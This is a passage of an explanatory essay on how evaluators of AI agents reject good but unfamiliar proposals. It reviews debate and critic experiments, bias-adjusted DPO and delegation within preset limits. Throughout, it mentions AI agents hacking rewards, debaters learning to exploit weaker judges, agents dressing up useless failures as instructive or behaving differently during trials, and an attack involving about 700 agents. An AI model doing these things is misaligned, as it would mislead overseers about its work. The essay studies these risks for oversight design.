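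The saving doesn't matter for an AI evaluator because its rewards cost nothing. Its developer can penalise wrongful rejections as heavily as wrongful approvals if trials reveal some of the wrongful rejections.

### Critics and debates

An evaluator who isn't afraid of failure still has to recognise a good proposal. The agent can help by explaining why its action is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues allow this in their method but warn that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because a persuasive argument can win approval for a bad action.

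An experiment with people supports the warning. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic airliners. Participants chose between two conflicting statements about one of these developments, read arguments by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the subject.

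When one copy of the model argued for a single statement, either the true one or the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when two copies argued for opposite statements, an arrangement called debate. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The best results came from groups of participants who read the debate and then took a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

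This is encouraging for unfamiliar proposals, because the participants often had to accept something that contradicted what they believed. However, 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and by the earlier formula, evaluators who chose between actions with that accuracy would still lose about three-quarters of the possible gain. The improvement may not spread to related questions. When participants read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.5 may well also have had the facts needed to judge the statements already, but neither debater can have the results of a plan nobody has tried.

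Debate helped AI judges less than it helped people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. Both judges started with much better answers than the people did, so they had fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones they could abandon.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked more closely at when a critic helps an AI judge. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, and another copy of it acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Elasky and colleagues compared this with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed, using a score that weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally.

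The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models tested, and had no clear effect in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test for both conditions with little effort before relying on a critic.

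A critic can help a good but strange proposal by failing to find anything wrong with it. Suppose an evaluator thinks that 30% of strange proposals are good. If a critic endorses 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, its endorsement raises the probability that a proposal is good to

0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21) = 0.56.

But if the critic endorses 60% of both kinds, its endorsement leaves the probability at 30%. A critic that understands strange plans no better than the evaluator does will not help any of them win approval.

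Critics have mostly helped judges reject more incorrect solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. Elasky and colleagues consider this asymmetry useful because a wrongful approval teaches a model bad reasoning, whereas a wrongful rejection "only" withholds a reward. That may be true for a single answer, but repeated wrongful rejections can be just as serious because the agent will stop proposing a good kind of action if the evaluator keeps rejecting it. One hopeful exception was the judge Claude Opus 4.5, which had the opposite leaning from the other judges before it read any arguments, and whose largest shift was towards accepting correct solutions. A critic may therefore help good proposals most when the evaluator starts out too inclined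 to reject.

Critics add fairly little work. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The greater risk is that training teaches models to win arguments rather than inform the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments that trained models through debate. In one, Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking than with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, Wells and colleagues found that debate with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

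### Correcting the scores

If evaluators reliably mark down unfamiliar work, a developer could add something back. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, present a general method for doing this. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between two answers without building a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO assumes that people choose according to quality, with some random error. The new method assumes that a person compares

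q₁ + θg₁ with q₂ + θg₂

where q₁ and q₂ measure the quality of the two answers, g is 1 if an answer has some feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the strength of the person's bias towards that feature. With two equally good answers, a θ of 1 makes the person choose the one with the feature 73% of the time.

The developer names the feature, and training estimates θ along with the other parameters. The model learns less from a choice when the person picked the answer with the favoured feature, because bias may explain that choice, and more when the person picked the other answer despite the bias.

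Ferrara and colleagues first tested the method on answers that ended with a signature, using simulated raters who were biased towards some kinds of names. A model that signed with a woman's name about half the time before training did so 96% of the time after ordinary DPO, but only about 55% of the time after the bias-adjusted version. Across two features and two models, the adjustment removed 81% to 95% of the shift. They also tested it on choices by 227 real people, who tended to prefer longer answers. Ordinary DPO lengthened answers by an average of 96 tokens in the smaller model and 68 in the larger one, and the adjustment removed about half of the increase. The adjustment did not lower the quality ratings given by another AI model, but those ratings were hard to interpret in the length test because that model also favoured long answers.

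It is hard to decide what counts as bias. Suppose people choose the familiar plan over the unfamiliar one 73% of the time. The plans may be equally good, with θ equal to 1. But the familiar plan may also be better by 1, with no bias, or worse by 1, with θ equal to 2. All three cases would produce the same votes. Ferrara and colleagues proved that how biased people are relative to one another can be inferred from their choices, but how much of a shared preference is bias cannot.

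By default, their method keeps the feature as common as it was in the model before this training, so an agent that rarely proposed unfamiliar plans would continue to propose them rarely. The developer can choose a different target, and Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative choice. It clearly is when the feature is the gender of a name, but for familiarity it is partly a question of fact. Trials can show whether unfamiliar plans do as well as familiar ones, and without that evidence the developer has to guess at the target.

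A wrong guess can have a large effect because training magnifies it. Suppose β, the setting that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, is 0.1. Adding 0.2 too much to the scores of unfamiliar plans then multiplies the odds of proposing one by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. Evaluators' scores may also need to be lowered rather than raised, as with the reviewers who overrated AI-written research proposals.

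Correcting one preference can also strengthen another. When Ferrara and colleagues applied an older length correction at the strength its inventors recommended, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the model formatted more of them with headings and lists. The new method can correct for several features at once, but only those that a developer has thought of and a program can measure, which may not include how unusual a plan is.

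Even a perfect correction only removes the bias. It leaves the random error in evaluators' judgements, which only better information can reduce.

### Approving limits instead of actions

An evaluator can sometimes avoid judging an unfamiliar action. In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Bengt Holmstrom asked what an employer should do if a better-informed employee has somewhat different preferences and the employer can't use pay to align those preferences. The employer can set limits and let the employee choose freely within them.

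Suppose the best size for a project is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the employee knows it. The employee always wants the project to be 0.2 larger than that, and the employer's loss is the square of the error. If the employer fixes the size at 0.5, the average loss is 0.083. If the employee chooses freely, it is 0.04. Letting the employee choose any size up to a cap of 0.8 does best, with an average loss of 0.029, because the cap prevents the largest excesses but leaves most decisions to the employee, who knows more. The right cap depends on the bias, and would be 0.9 if the employee wanted projects to be only 0.1 too large.

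The employer never has to understand why the employee chose 0.37. Similarly, a logistics manager could let the warehouse agent move up to 2% of the stock each week, as long as the stock could be returned within a few days. The manager would only have to judge whether those limits are safe. The agent could then act on a pattern that nobody else can see, without having to simplify its plan.

Limits also change how often unfamiliar actions have to succeed. If a good opaque action gains 1 and the agent can undo a failed one at a loss of 0.5, only a third of them have to be good to break even, compared with more than 95% when a harmful one lost 20.

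This only works if the manager keeps to the arrangement. If the manager steps in whenever a move looks odd, the agent again needs approval for each action. Lukyanov and colleagues similarly assume that the organisation commits in advance to carrying out whatever its adviser recommends, and they give research budgets with preauthorised stages as an example.

The manager saves a lot of time, but somebody has to know which actions are really reversible. An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't take back an email. There also has to be a limit on the total loss as well as on the loss from each action, because a hundred failures that each lose 0.5 add up to a loss of 50. The total limit must cover all the agents that might act together. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, and a rule about what each one could do alone might not have covered what they could do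 as a group.

If nobody judges a delegated agent's individual actions, approval can't teach the agent which ones are good, so it has to rely on what it learned earlier or learn from results. Strict limits would reduce the immediate damage from reward hacking while the agent learns from results, but it might keep hacking rewards once those limits are loosened. Delegation therefore best suits an agent that already knows good unfamiliar actions and would otherwise have to give them up.

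The table also includes remedies from earlier sections, since a developer would have to choose among all of them or combine several.

| Design | Loss it addresses | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Giving credit for what an early failure teaches | The agent avoids methods that pay off only later | The agent makes useless failures sound instructive |
| Protecting human evaluators from blame | Evaluators reject good proposals to be safe | Evaluators approve carelessly |
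| AI critics and debate | Evaluators can't tell which unfamiliar proposals are good | Critics share the agent's blind spots or learn to mislead |
| Bias-adjusted scores | Evaluators favour familiar work of equal quality | Too large a correction favours bad strange actions |
| Approval of limits | Evaluators reject, or the agent simplifies, good low-stakes actions | Small harms add up or prove irreversible |
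| Trials of rejected actions | Nobody finds out that a rejected action works | Some trials do harm, or the agent behaves differently in them |
| Evaluators trained on results | Evaluators don't recognise what has worked before | Evaluators learn to approve tampering with the measurement |
| Translators for finished answers | The agent gives up accuracy to be clear | A clear explanation makes a wrong answer convincing |
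| Verbalized sampling | A model stops offering unusual answers it still knows | Evaluators have more poor answers to sort through |
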